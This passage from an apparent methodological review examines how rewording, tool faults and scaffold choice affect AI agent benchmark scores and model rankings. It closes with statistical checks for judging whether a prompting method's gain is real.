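Most of the frontier models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The newest models were generally a little more robust than older ones. Rabanser and colleagues applied the same capped ratio to tool faults, such as timeouts and server errors, and most models scored close to 1. They find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures but not a casual rewording.

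### Rewordings and tool faults

Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* dashboard listed 13 agents in March 2026. The table shows seven of them, identified by their accuracy on the original wording.

| Accuracy (%) | Prompt robustness | Fault robustness | Tasks with mixed results (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83.1 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 6 |
| 80.8 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 78.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 13 |
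| 72.3 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 11 |
| 59.2 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 42.3 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 15 |
| 32.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8 |

The last column is inferred from the dashboard's outcome-consistency column. Every value there equals a whole number of tasks divided by 26, as expected if it counts the tasks on which all runs had the same outcome, though the published paper uses a different formula. The remaining tasks had mixed results even though the wording did not change.

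Across all 13 agents, prompt robustness averaged 0.91 and fault robustness 0.97. Prompt robustness was lower than fault robustness for ten agents and equal for the other three. Ten differences in the same direction would be very unlikely if the two tests were equally hard, so the pattern is probably not due to chance. Average prompt robustness is similar, at 0.89, on Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* dashboard, which covers all 50 tasks, including the flawed ones.

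But the fault test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault. According to the published code, the program around the tool then retried the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that a call failed for good was therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2%. In a task with ten calls, fewer than one attempt in five would contain even one lasting failure, and the agent could still make the call again. Much of the apparent resilience may belong to the retry code rather than the models.

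*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a much harsher fault test and found the opposite order. It applied 22 kinds of change to 199 single-turn requests and tested 21 models, nearly all of them open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Typos and paraphrasing in the request, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions lowered each model's score by less than 5 points on average, and the average drop across all the models was about 2.7 points. Tool faults lowered scores by about 30 points.

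In this test, the first tool call always failed, and the grader scored only the model's next move. In 47% of one small model's failures, it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later instead. That might be the right response after an authentication error, but the grader gave it no credit. The two studies agree fairly well that rewordings usually lower performance only slightly on structured tasks. They disagree about faults mostly because the faults they introduced differed in severity.

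### What the ratio leaves out

Because the score is capped at 1, it does not show any gain from rewording. An agent that rises from 50% on the original wording to 60% on the paraphrases gets the same score as one that stays at 50%, even though the first agent's results depend on the wording and the second's may not. A large gain is also a sign of sensitivity, since the benchmark's original wording has no special status.

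The cap also makes chance variation look like fragility. The agent with 78.5% accuracy had runs that disagreed on half of the tasks. Even if it were equally capable under both wordings, its accuracy on the paraphrased tasks would land a few points above or below its accuracy on the originals. Because the cap removes only the chance gains, the agent would average about 0.98, which matches the score it received.

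Run-to-run variation also matters for larger drops. The most accurate agent, with a ratio of 0.93, lost about 6 points. Assuming five paraphrased attempts per task that vary about as much as the original ones, the 95% margin from chance alone is 5 to 6 points. The agent with a ratio of 0.74 lost about 11 points, against a margin of 8 to 10, so its sensitivity to paraphrasing is better established, though still only for these 26 tasks.

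Even without noise, an average can miss changes that cancel out. The following invented example has ten tasks.

| Tasks | Chance of success, original | Chance of success, reworded | Chance that an original and a reworded attempt differ | Chance that two attempts with the same wording differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
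| 9–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Accuracy is 60% with either wording, so prompt robustness is a perfect 1.00, even though the rewording made task 5 fail and task 6 succeed. Counting changed outcomes detects this but overstates the effect, because three tasks in ten change on average and one of them would have changed without the rewording. Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives 0.2, which correctly reflects the two tasks in ten that the rewording affected.

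The subtraction works in general. If p is a task's chance of success with the original wording and q its chance with the paraphrase, then

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The first bracket is the chance that the outcome changes between wordings. The second is the chance that it changes between two attempts with the same wording, averaged over the two wordings. The difference between the brackets is zero only when the wording has no effect on that task, and improvements and losses both increase it. Estimating it requires repeated attempts with each paraphrase and with the original.

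The ratio also describes only one agent, so it isn't enough to determine whether a prompting method keeps its gain over a baseline under paraphrasing. Suppose a method scores 60% and its baseline 50%. If both have a prompt robustness of 0.9, the gain shrinks from 10 points to 9. If the method's robustness is 0.9 and the baseline's is 1.0, the gain falls to 4 points, or less if the baseline's score rose, because the ratio is capped at 1.0.

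### A close paraphrase of each stage

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) split penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, into stages and scored models on each one. To check whether wording affected the scores, they wrote one paraphrase of each stage's prompt and had two authors confirm that it asked for the same thing. They then tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max.

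The 24 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by 0.032 on average, and 19 of them changed by no more than 0.03. GPT-3.5-Turbo's recall when gathering possible weaknesses changed the most, falling from 0.41 to 0.25. The main conclusions stayed the same, since all three models still struggled to choose the next step of an attack and to write code that carried it out.

At least 15 of the 24 scores rose, and the capped ratio would be 1.00 for every one of them. The ratio can also make a trivial drop look serious when the baseline is very low. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score for choosing the next step fell only from 0.07 to 0.05, but that gives a ratio of about 0.7, near the bottom of the range on the airline dashboard.

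This is good evidence that careful paraphrases don't much change how well these models perform at each stage. It is weaker evidence about whole agents. Yang and colleagues didn't run complete attacks with the paraphrased prompts, so they couldn't see whether a small change at one stage affects the next. They also tested only one paraphrase per prompt, which is too few to find a wording that happens to work badly.

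### Indirect and formal requests

Larger changes to the wording can reduce performance much more. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants and other tool-using agents in ten styles. An indirect request hints at what the user wants or states a need instead of asking for it. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra on two agent benchmarks, with three runs per condition. In ToolTalk's 50 conversations, the agent must make every required call without taking a wrong action. The 90 WorkBench tasks involve email, and the grader checks the final state of a simulated workplace.

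| Change in success (points) | ToolTalk (baseline 52.7%) | WorkBench (baseline 90.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| Casual | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Verbose | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Concise | −9.0 | +4.1 |
| Formal | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Indirect | −22.4 | −10.7 |

The losses from formal and indirect phrasing were statistically significant on both benchmarks. The casual style, with its shorthand and loose punctuation, had no significant effect on either. It is the closest match to the naturalistic paraphrases that Rabanser and colleagues used, so the two studies are compatible on τ-bench-like tasks. A developer who tested only typos and slang would miss the larger losses from formal and indirect phrasing.

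The agents mostly failed by doing too little. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls they made fell by about 11 percentage points with indirect requests and 10 with formal ones, while the rate of incorrect actions didn't change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks with no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2%, an increase nearly equal to the drop in success rate. How often agents call tools seems to matter here, as it did for questions about molecules, although these tools carry out work instead of returning an answer.

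Chen and colleagues think hiding the main request causes the problem. Their indirect versions often dropped the original verb, and the formal ones often moved it into a subordinate clause, as in "I would appreciate it if you could send the file." This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it separately, for example by writing formal requests that begin with a plain command.

Rewording the requests also changed how models compared. On ToolTalk, Kimi K2.6 scored 2 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini with the original wording. When the published score changes are applied, Kimi leads by about 15 points with formal requests and trails by about 6 with verbose ones. With only 50 conversations, some of this variation is surely due to chance, but a two-point lead under one wording is clearly poor evidence for choosing between the models.

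The choice of measure can change which model looks more robust. With indirect requests, GPT-5.4 mini lost fewer points than Terra (19.7 compared with 22.4), but Terra kept a larger share of its original score (about 57% compared with 47%).

### Paraphrases that change the task

A paraphrase test relies on both versions posing the same task. One of Rabanser and colleagues' GAIA-style examples breaks this assumption. The original task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names both France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. This makes the task easier, but because of the cap, any resulting improvement affects the score only if it offsets losses on other tasks.

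A paraphrase can also make a task harder by dropping a detail, such as the unit or format that an exact-match grader requires. Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to preserve all information, but the only filtering they describe removed formatting artefacts and versions shorter than ten characters. They don't report how many paraphrases changed the task, so some of the losses on GAIA may come from missing details.

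Another of their tests gives some support to this explanation. To measure robustness to changes in the environment, they altered tool outputs and made small changes to the GAIA questions, such as using lower case, rewriting dates and adding "please". Most models were robust to these changes, so superficial changes seem unlikely to explain all of the larger losses under paraphrasing.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies 12 kinds of change to 25 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks in realistic software. On average across five models, removing information from the user's request hurt performance far more than any other change, even though the agent could ask for the missing detail. Removing information isn't paraphrasing, but a paraphrase that accidentally leaves something out could have the same effect, much as the shortened coding requests did.

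Chen and colleagues took more care to preserve meaning. A program checked that numbers and other fixed details were unchanged, and a model judged whether each version still made the same request. Two authors then labelled 120 versions and agreed with each other on every judgement of intent. However, only 64 of the 90 indirect WorkBench requests passed all the checks, which suggests it is hard to ask for an action indirectly without changing the request.

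Even a version that passes may leave doubt about whether the user wants the agent to act. An assistant that reads "Priya still hasn't had the agenda" could send the agenda or ask whether it should. Asking is reasonable, especially if sending the wrong email would be embarrassing, but a grader that checks only the final state counts it as a failure. Part of the drop in scores on indirect requests may therefore come from caution rather than misunderstanding.

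A test without actions avoids most of this problem. Chen and colleagues also asked Terra 400 questions about the contents of an email archive. Indirect phrasing lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, far less than on either agent benchmark. The tasks and graders differ too much for a precise comparison, but a smaller loss is expected if the larger ones come partly from doubt about whether to act.

### Task length and newer models

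Rabanser and colleagues suggest that paraphrases did more harm on GAIA than on τ-bench because GAIA's tasks are more open. A reworded airline request still leads to the same few tools, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a different web search and send every later step in the wrong direction. Another possible reason is that the τ-bench customer can correct a misunderstanding, whereas a GAIA agent has only the question. The agents also used a ReAct-style loop on GAIA and ordinary tool calling on τ-bench, which may have contributed.

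Large losses can occur even without compounding errors. ToolTalk's test program restores the correct conversation history before each turn, so a mistake on one turn can't affect the next. Success still fell by 22.4 points with indirect requests, about twice the fall in the share of required calls made. The scoring rule probably accounts for much of this, because one missing call fails the whole conversation.

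The effect of rewording also depends on the agent's tools. In the email-archive test, adding irrelevant chatter to a question lowered the score by about 26 points when the assistant used keyword search, because the extra words often kept the right email out of the top five results. With a learned search model, the score fell by about 3 points. Someone who tested only the first system might blame the language model for a weakness in the search engine.

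Newer models are not reliably more robust to rewording. Rabanser and colleagues found modest improvements, and the largest change in the penetration-testing study came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the oldest model tested. But in the email study, GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest baseline scores and also had significant losses under more styles and dialects than the other two models. Across ten models, Xu and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between general capability and robustness to their changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash differed by one point on a general capability index, yet on a benchmark of professional work, V4-Pro lost 4.4% of its score and V4-Flash lost 46.6%.

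## What leaderboard records show about scaffolds

Some leaderboards list the same model in several scaffolds, each with its own prompt. Unlike the paraphrase tests, which changed only the request, these records show how far a model's score and rank depend on the scaffold. They are weaker evidence about prompts, because scaffolds also differ in their tools, memory and control flow.

One large set of records comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Princeton University hosts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. Earlier results were hard to compare across models because researchers had run four or more of the models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

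### What changes along with the prompt

HAL usually pairs a specialist scaffold, written for one benchmark, with a generalist one. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the specialist uses tool calling. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, explains that in the generalist scaffold the model takes every action by writing and running Python code.

The leaderboard's *TAU-bench Airline* page lists eleven model configurations twice, evidently once in each scaffold, and the two scores for each configuration differ by 20 points on average. OpenAI's o4-mini, at high reasoning effort, completed 56% of the tasks with the tool-calling agent and 18% in the other scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 50%. So o4-mini was slightly ahead of Claude in one scaffold and at least 32 points behind in the other. With only 50 tasks and one run per score, the small lead could easily be luck, but the deficit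 is too large for that.

Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the prompt, because the two scaffolds also differ in the form of every action. Gundlach and colleagues list many other things that scaffolds control, including how the agent stores and compresses old text, whether it calls other models, whether it votes over several answers, and when it stops. Their data are too coarse to separate these components. The prompt's effect could even be larger than the scaffold gap, because a poor set of tools can offset the benefit of a good prompt.

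τ-bench's own four agents come closer to a prompt comparison, since they work with the same tools and differ mainly in their instructions and call format. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried all four (tool calling, act-only, ReAct and few-shot, which adds exemplars) with three models on 15 retail tasks. ReAct did worst for every model, although it had beaten act-only prompting in the original τ-bench tests. Changing the agent moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points, and the few-shot agent tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5. But 26.7 points is four tasks, and the tripled lead is three tasks instead of one. With a single attempt at each task, this is a hint at most.

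Kapoor and colleagues found a clear prompt effect by analysing logs. AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess, which lowered some models' scores. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, declined to answer even when it had found the right information, because it wasn't sure the information was sufficient. Like WebArena's hint about impossible tasks, this single instruction changes when an agent gives up.

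### Generalizability theory

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) asked whether a ranking of models would hold if the tasks or scaffold changed. They used a later and larger set of HAL records, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. The prompt-robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues concerns one fixed agent rather than a ranking of models.

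The method, generalizability theory, comes from psychological testing. Suppose several teachers mark several essays by each pupil. The marks vary because some pupils write better, some topics are harder and some teachers are stricter, but also because a particular teacher may like a particular pupil's style. Researchers use the theory to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation and, from that, how far they can trust a given conclusion. For agents, models correspond to pupils, tasks to topics and scaffolds to teachers.

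If each model tries t tasks in each of s scaffolds, the reliability of the model ranking is

R = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/t + σ²(MS)/s + σ²(e)/(ts)]

where each σ² is a variance.

| Term | Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(M) | Differences between models that persist across tasks and scaffolds | Nothing, since this is the signal |
| σ²(MT)/t | Some models suit some tasks better than others | More tasks |
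| σ²(MS)/s | Some models suit some scaffolds better than others | More scaffolds |
| σ²(e)/(ts) | Everything else, including luck in a single attempt | More of either |

R runs from 0 to 1. It equals the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would get on average over all tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. Task difficulty and overall scaffold quality don't affect R, because anything that raises every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking. The variances are on the log-odds scale, where a success rate p becomes ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0 and 73% becomes about 1.

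With unlimited tasks, two of the terms vanish and the formula becomes

R = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MS)/s]

More tasks can't bring R above this ceiling. Only more scaffolds can.

The calculation changes if the aim is to rank systems, meaning fixed pairs of a model and a scaffold. A company choosing an agent to deploy wants to know which pair works best, whatever the reason. For that purpose, the scaffold's quality and its fit with the model are signal, and only the variation between tasks and attempts is noise.

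### Ranking systems and ranking models

The table shows the reliabilities that Hardy and colleagues estimated for each HAL benchmark.

| Benchmark | Models | Model–scaffold pairs | R for systems | R for models | R for models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 13 | 23 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| AssistantBench | 18 | 30 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| GAIA | 21 | 34 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
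| USACO | 13 | 14 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 24 | 26 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench airline | 23 | 42 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 19 | 25 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| SciCode | 17 | 37 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 34 | 56 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems very reliably, with R between 0.935 and 0.994, but they rank models less reliably, with R between 0.148 and 0.841. At the lowest value, a model's measured score has a correlation of 0.38 with the score it would get across many scaffolds. Unlimited tasks would raise R for models by at most 0.097, and by less than 0.01 on four of the benchmarks.

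A related measure, inter-scaffold reliability, is the expected agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks. It ranges from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. These values are almost the same as the two benchmarks' R for models. This is expected if the published R describes a ranking from one scaffold (s = 1), because the formulas for the two measures then have the same denominator.

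On that reading, the GAIA ceiling of 0.325 implies that σ²(MS) is about 2.1 times σ²(M). Adding a second scaffold would halve the scaffold term and raise the ceiling to 0.49, and using four scaffolds would raise it to 0.66. Running unlimited tasks in the first scaffold would add 0.007.

A prompting method tested with a single wording faces the same kind of ceiling.

Hardy and colleagues also found that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of drawing them all from one, would raise the reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. How well a model happens to suit any one benchmark then has less effect on the ranking.

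According to the same analysis, there is an 84% probability that success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. A new scaffold, like a paraphrase, can therefore change which tasks a model solves without changing the total.

### Few scaffolds and wide intervals

These estimates rest on very few scaffolds. Each benchmark has two or three, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, is the extreme case, with 13 models and only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so just one model ran in both scaffolds. Its R of 0.375 is therefore almost no evidence of how changing the scaffold would affect other models.

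The uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so two scaffolds might rank the models in almost unrelated orders or agree moderately well. On CORE-Bench Hard it runs from 0.631 to 0.947. Hardy and colleagues used Bayesian estimates, which combine the data with a starting assumption about how large each variance is likely to be. That assumption affects the result more when there is less data. On AssistantBench, the estimate of R for models also depends on whether it is summarized by the median, which is 0.182, or the mean, which is 0.260.

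Pooling all nine benchmarks helps estimate how much models vary, but it doesn't help much with scaffolds. The best estimates are nearly identical, with standard deviations of 0.78 for models and 0.79 for scaffolds on the log-odds scale. But the interval for models runs from 0.52 to 1.07, while the one for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74, so scaffolds could matter hardly at all or about twice as much as models.

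As a check, the study also analysed part of the Harbor Index, a collection of 82 difficult tasks from 29 benchmarks. The results also supported spreading tasks over several benchmarks. However, the data covered only 18 of the 36 possible pairs of nine models and four scaffolds, and most average scores were below 20%.

A good benchmark can also have a low R. If the models are nearly equal, σ²(M) is small and no ranking of them can be reliable. For that reason, Hardy and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models and scaffolds in these records. The records are also ageing, since HAL has paused adding new models and the newest models on its airline page date from August 2025.

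### How many points a scaffold is worth

Two studies at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, seem to disagree about how much scaffolds affect performance. *How good is your harness?* used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. It found that picking the best scaffold improved scores about as much as picking the best model, and that some scaffolds worked better with some models than with others.

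*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) tested two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Pass rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was distinguishable from zero. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out real differences of several points, but these results don't suggest that the scaffold mattered as much as a typical change of model.

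The choice of scaffold greatly affected cost, with tokens per solved task differing by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also had its own typical failures, which appeared with both models. OpenCode's agents, for example, tended to loop idly until time ran out. Judged by pass rates alone, these scaffolds would seem nearly interchangeable, even though one might cost many times more to run than another.

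Huang and Sun (2026), in *Does the Harness Matter?*, found something similar on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of about 150 long professional tasks that they help run. Programs grade these tasks against hidden reference answers, according to Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* page. Scores in the OpenClaw scaffold differed by 18 points between the weakest and strongest models, but scores for the same model differed by only 5 to 6 points across scaffolds. Huang and Sun also removed many of OpenClaw's features to make a smaller scaffold, ALE-Claw, which scored in the same range at 41% lower cost and in 60% less time.

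These spans, like the spreads across wordings, depend on how many things were compared, so they are only a rough measure of relative importance. Still, the result is a useful counterexample to the idea that more elaborate scaffolds are better.

### Sharing the variation between model and scaffold

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, treated an agent's ability as the sum of a model effect, a scaffold effect and an extra effect for the particular pairing of the two. He estimated how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from each effect, again on the log-odds scale.

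| Share of variation in ability (%) | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 overlapping runs | 81 | 14 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88 | 8 | 4 |

The first two rows show that sparse records can mislead. On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models each appear in only one scaffold. When a company submits its new model in its own new scaffold, the records can't separate the effects of the two, and the estimated split depends mostly on the statistical assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis using only runs whose model appeared in at least two scaffolds and whose scaffold had at least two models. The scaffold's share fell from 38% to 14%, though with so few runs left, the interval extends from 2% to 39%.

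Errors in the files can also distort the result. Two of the original 168 runs had broken result files that marked all or most tasks as unsolved. Including those runs made the variance of the pair effect more than five times as large.

The Terminal-Bench estimate is more precise, with an interval of 4% to 14% for the scaffold's share. The share is small only because the models differ much more than the scaffolds do, with a variance of 2.40 against 0.22. The scaffold variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.47, so an agent that solves half the tasks in an average scaffold would solve about 62% in one that is a standard deviation better. That 12-point gain is larger than most of the prompting gains in the earlier sections, so the small share does not contradict *How good is your harness?*, which used the same benchmark.

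### Why the estimates differ

A scaffold's share of the variation therefore depends heavily on which models are compared. Suppose Terminal-Bench's scaffolds were tested only with models of similar strength, and the model variance fell from 2.40 to 0.10 while the scaffold and pair variances stayed at 0.22 and 0.10. The model's share would drop from 88% to 24%, and the scaffold's would rise from 8% to 52% even though the scaffolds were no more powerful.

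Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often matters more than the model. They chose three models with nearly equal leaderboard scores and ran each one twice in each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal scaffold | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
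| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Zhang and colleagues restrict their argument to long tasks and models of comparable strength, and they don't claim that this ratio is universal. Their argument is reasonable for those cases, because the full scaffold beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points with all three models.

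The evidence about rankings is much weaker. Pairs of models reportedly changed order in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but if the models were equally good, chance alone would reverse the order in about half. No two models differed by more than 5 points in the same scaffold, and the unpaired margin of error is nearly 10 points. So the reversals may only mean that the models were equally good.

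The choice of scaffolds matters just as much. The minimal scaffold in that experiment didn't retry after errors or compress old text, while the full one checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. HAL pairs specialist scaffolds with generalist ones, which also makes large gaps likely. Vats and Golev compared only established, general-purpose scaffolds, which probably share most of the features that matter. Results from Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, fall in between. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found that changing the scaffold alone could shift GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It recommends using a single scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, to compare models.

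Gundlach and colleagues analysed HAL's scores after adjusting for cost, and found that scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation than models did. In the strongest cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another for about a hundredth of the price. Two such scaffolds would look equal in most of the other studies, which don't adjust for cost. However, most HAL scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the average difference between benchmarks, but that can't fully solve the problem.

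A study's estimate of the scaffold's share also depends on how it counts the interaction between model and scaffold. Bulut keeps the interaction separate as the pair effect, while *MedicalHarness* (2026) adds it to the scaffold's share. On Terminal-Bench, adding it would raise the scaffold's share from 8% to 12%. *MedicalHarness* improves on a leaderboard's design by running every model in every scaffold several times, so it can separate the interaction from ordinary variation between runs.

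Two studies of the same records appear to conflict on CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues found that scaffolds agreed best on this benchmark, but Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation there between the model rankings in two scaffolds, CORE-Agent and Claude Code. Only Claude models appear to have run in Claude Code. These models are few and similar to each other, so their order could easily change between scaffolds even if both reliably separated strong models from weak ones.

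How well a scaffold works can depend on the model. On SWE-bench Verified, one company's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the tasks with it, compared with 38% to 39% with two other scaffolds. Such cases seem to be exceptions on the two coding benchmarks, though. When Bulut predicted the score of a new model-scaffold combination from the model's and scaffold's other results, the average error was about 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on Terminal-Bench. Predicting from the mean score of the model's other runs alone was about as accurate, with errors of 7 and 5 points.

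### Test tasks among the exemplars

A scaffold can also raise scores by giving the agent answers to test tasks. One of HAL's original scaffolds for τ-bench airline was the benchmark's own few-shot agent, which reads solved examples from a demonstration file before it starts. Some of those examples came from the test set, so the agent could copy the solutions to those tasks from its prompt.

Kapoor and colleagues found the leak by using a language model to analyse the agents' logs, after they had paid for the runs. They excluded the agent from their analysis, and HAL removed its results from the leaderboard on 8 December 2025. Anyone who saw only the scores would have mistaken the leak's effect for a benefit of few-shot prompting.

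The leak may also affect the later τ-bench figures from Hardy and colleagues, because the few-shot agent is one of their three scaffolds for that benchmark. Their main conclusion about extra tasks doesn't depend on τ-bench. Leaving it out would strengthen the conclusion, because τ-bench shows the largest benefit from unlimited tasks, 0.097, and the next largest is 0.055. The 15-task comparison of τ-bench agents is less likely to be affected, because it used retail tasks and the known leak is in a file for the airline tasks.

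Huang and Sun describe an audit that found similar problems on Terminal-Bench, where some scaffolds exposed the grader's files to the agent or added an AGENTS.md file containing answers. In one case, replacing the affected runs with runs of the same model in a clean scaffold lowered the pass rate from 81.8% to 71.7%. That drop of about ten points is larger than any gap Vats and Golev found between scaffolds, and such differences came partly from text in the prompt.

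## Checks to report before crediting a method with a gain

Like leaked answers, most of the other errors described in the earlier sections are hard to spot in a published score. They include an untuned baseline, a prompt wording that happened to score well, and a program that couldn't read the model's tool calls. A researcher who claims a gain can rule out most of these errors with seven checks, listed roughly in the order in which they would be done.

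| Check | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. State whether the claim concerns a prompt, a method, a model or a whole system | A method works in general, when one text worked in one scaffold |
| 2. Give the method and the baseline equal prompt tuning | The method helped, when the extra tuning did |
| 3. Choose prompts on separate tasks | A prompt is good, when it was lucky on the test tasks |
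| 4. Run both sides under the same set of wordings | The gain belongs to the method, when it belongs to one wording |
| 5. Repeat the runs | The gain is real, when a second run would have erased it |
| 6. Report the average gain, its range, any sign changes and the cost | The gain is dependable and free, when some wordings reverse it or a bigger budget explains it |
| 7. Publish the prompts and logs | Two scores are comparable, when they come from different set-ups |

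### What the claim covers

Testing a claim about a single prompt only requires running that prompt repeatedly on enough tasks. A claim about a method such as ReAct covers every reasonable way of writing it, so the test also has to vary the wording, and the model too unless the claim names one. The most common mistake is to test one prompt and draw a conclusion about the method. A claim about a model should hold across wordings and scaffolds. For a claim about a whole system, the model, prompt and scaffold all stay fixed.

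The Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) includes a similar item, which all ten of the assessed benchmarks met. But the item only covers whether a benchmark tests a model or an agent framework, so a paper could meet it and still credit a method with a gain that came from the prompt.

### The best of five prompts

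Suppose a method and its baseline are equally good, and scores on each side vary across wordings with a standard deviation of 5 points. A team tries five prompts for its method and keeps the best, but writes only one for the baseline. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the method appears to gain about 5.8 points (5 × 1.163). The false gain would be 9.3 points with 20 prompts and 12.5 with 100. For comparison, ReAct's thoughts added 1.7 and 2.0 points on the two knowledge benchmarks in 2022.

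Some of those 5.8 points may reflect a better prompt, and the rest are luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ the multiplier (1.163 for five candidates) and h² the share of the measured variance that reflects real differences between prompts. Ignoring any error in the baseline's own score, the winner's score is too high by an average of

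(1 − h²) × σ × κ

If half of the variance reflects real differences between prompts, the winning prompt is 2.9 points better than a typical one. The other 2.9 points of its lead come from the particular test tasks and would disappear on new ones. Choosing the prompt on separate tasks removes only those points. The real improvement would still count in the method's favour unless the baseline had the same tuning, so a fair comparison needs both separate tasks for choosing the prompt and equal tuning for the baseline.

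Equal tuning means trying the same number of candidates on the same development tasks, with similar effort. Even then, the method and the baseline may not benefit equally. If the method's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across wordings and the baseline's only 2, choosing the best of five wordings adds about 5.8 points to the method and 2.3 to the baseline. That 3.5-point difference matters to a developer who plans to tune the prompt, but not to one who will write it once, so it is best to report both the average gain and the tuned gain.

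A similar bias arises when a team writes up only the methods that beat the baseline. A method that actually lowers the score by 2 points, tested with noise that has a standard deviation of 2 points, will look better than the baseline about one time in six. By the same paper's calculation, the error in those cases averages about 3 points, so the published results would show an average gain of about 1 point.

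### Separate tasks for choosing a prompt

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this bias comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data. It can occur even if the model learns nothing from the test tasks.

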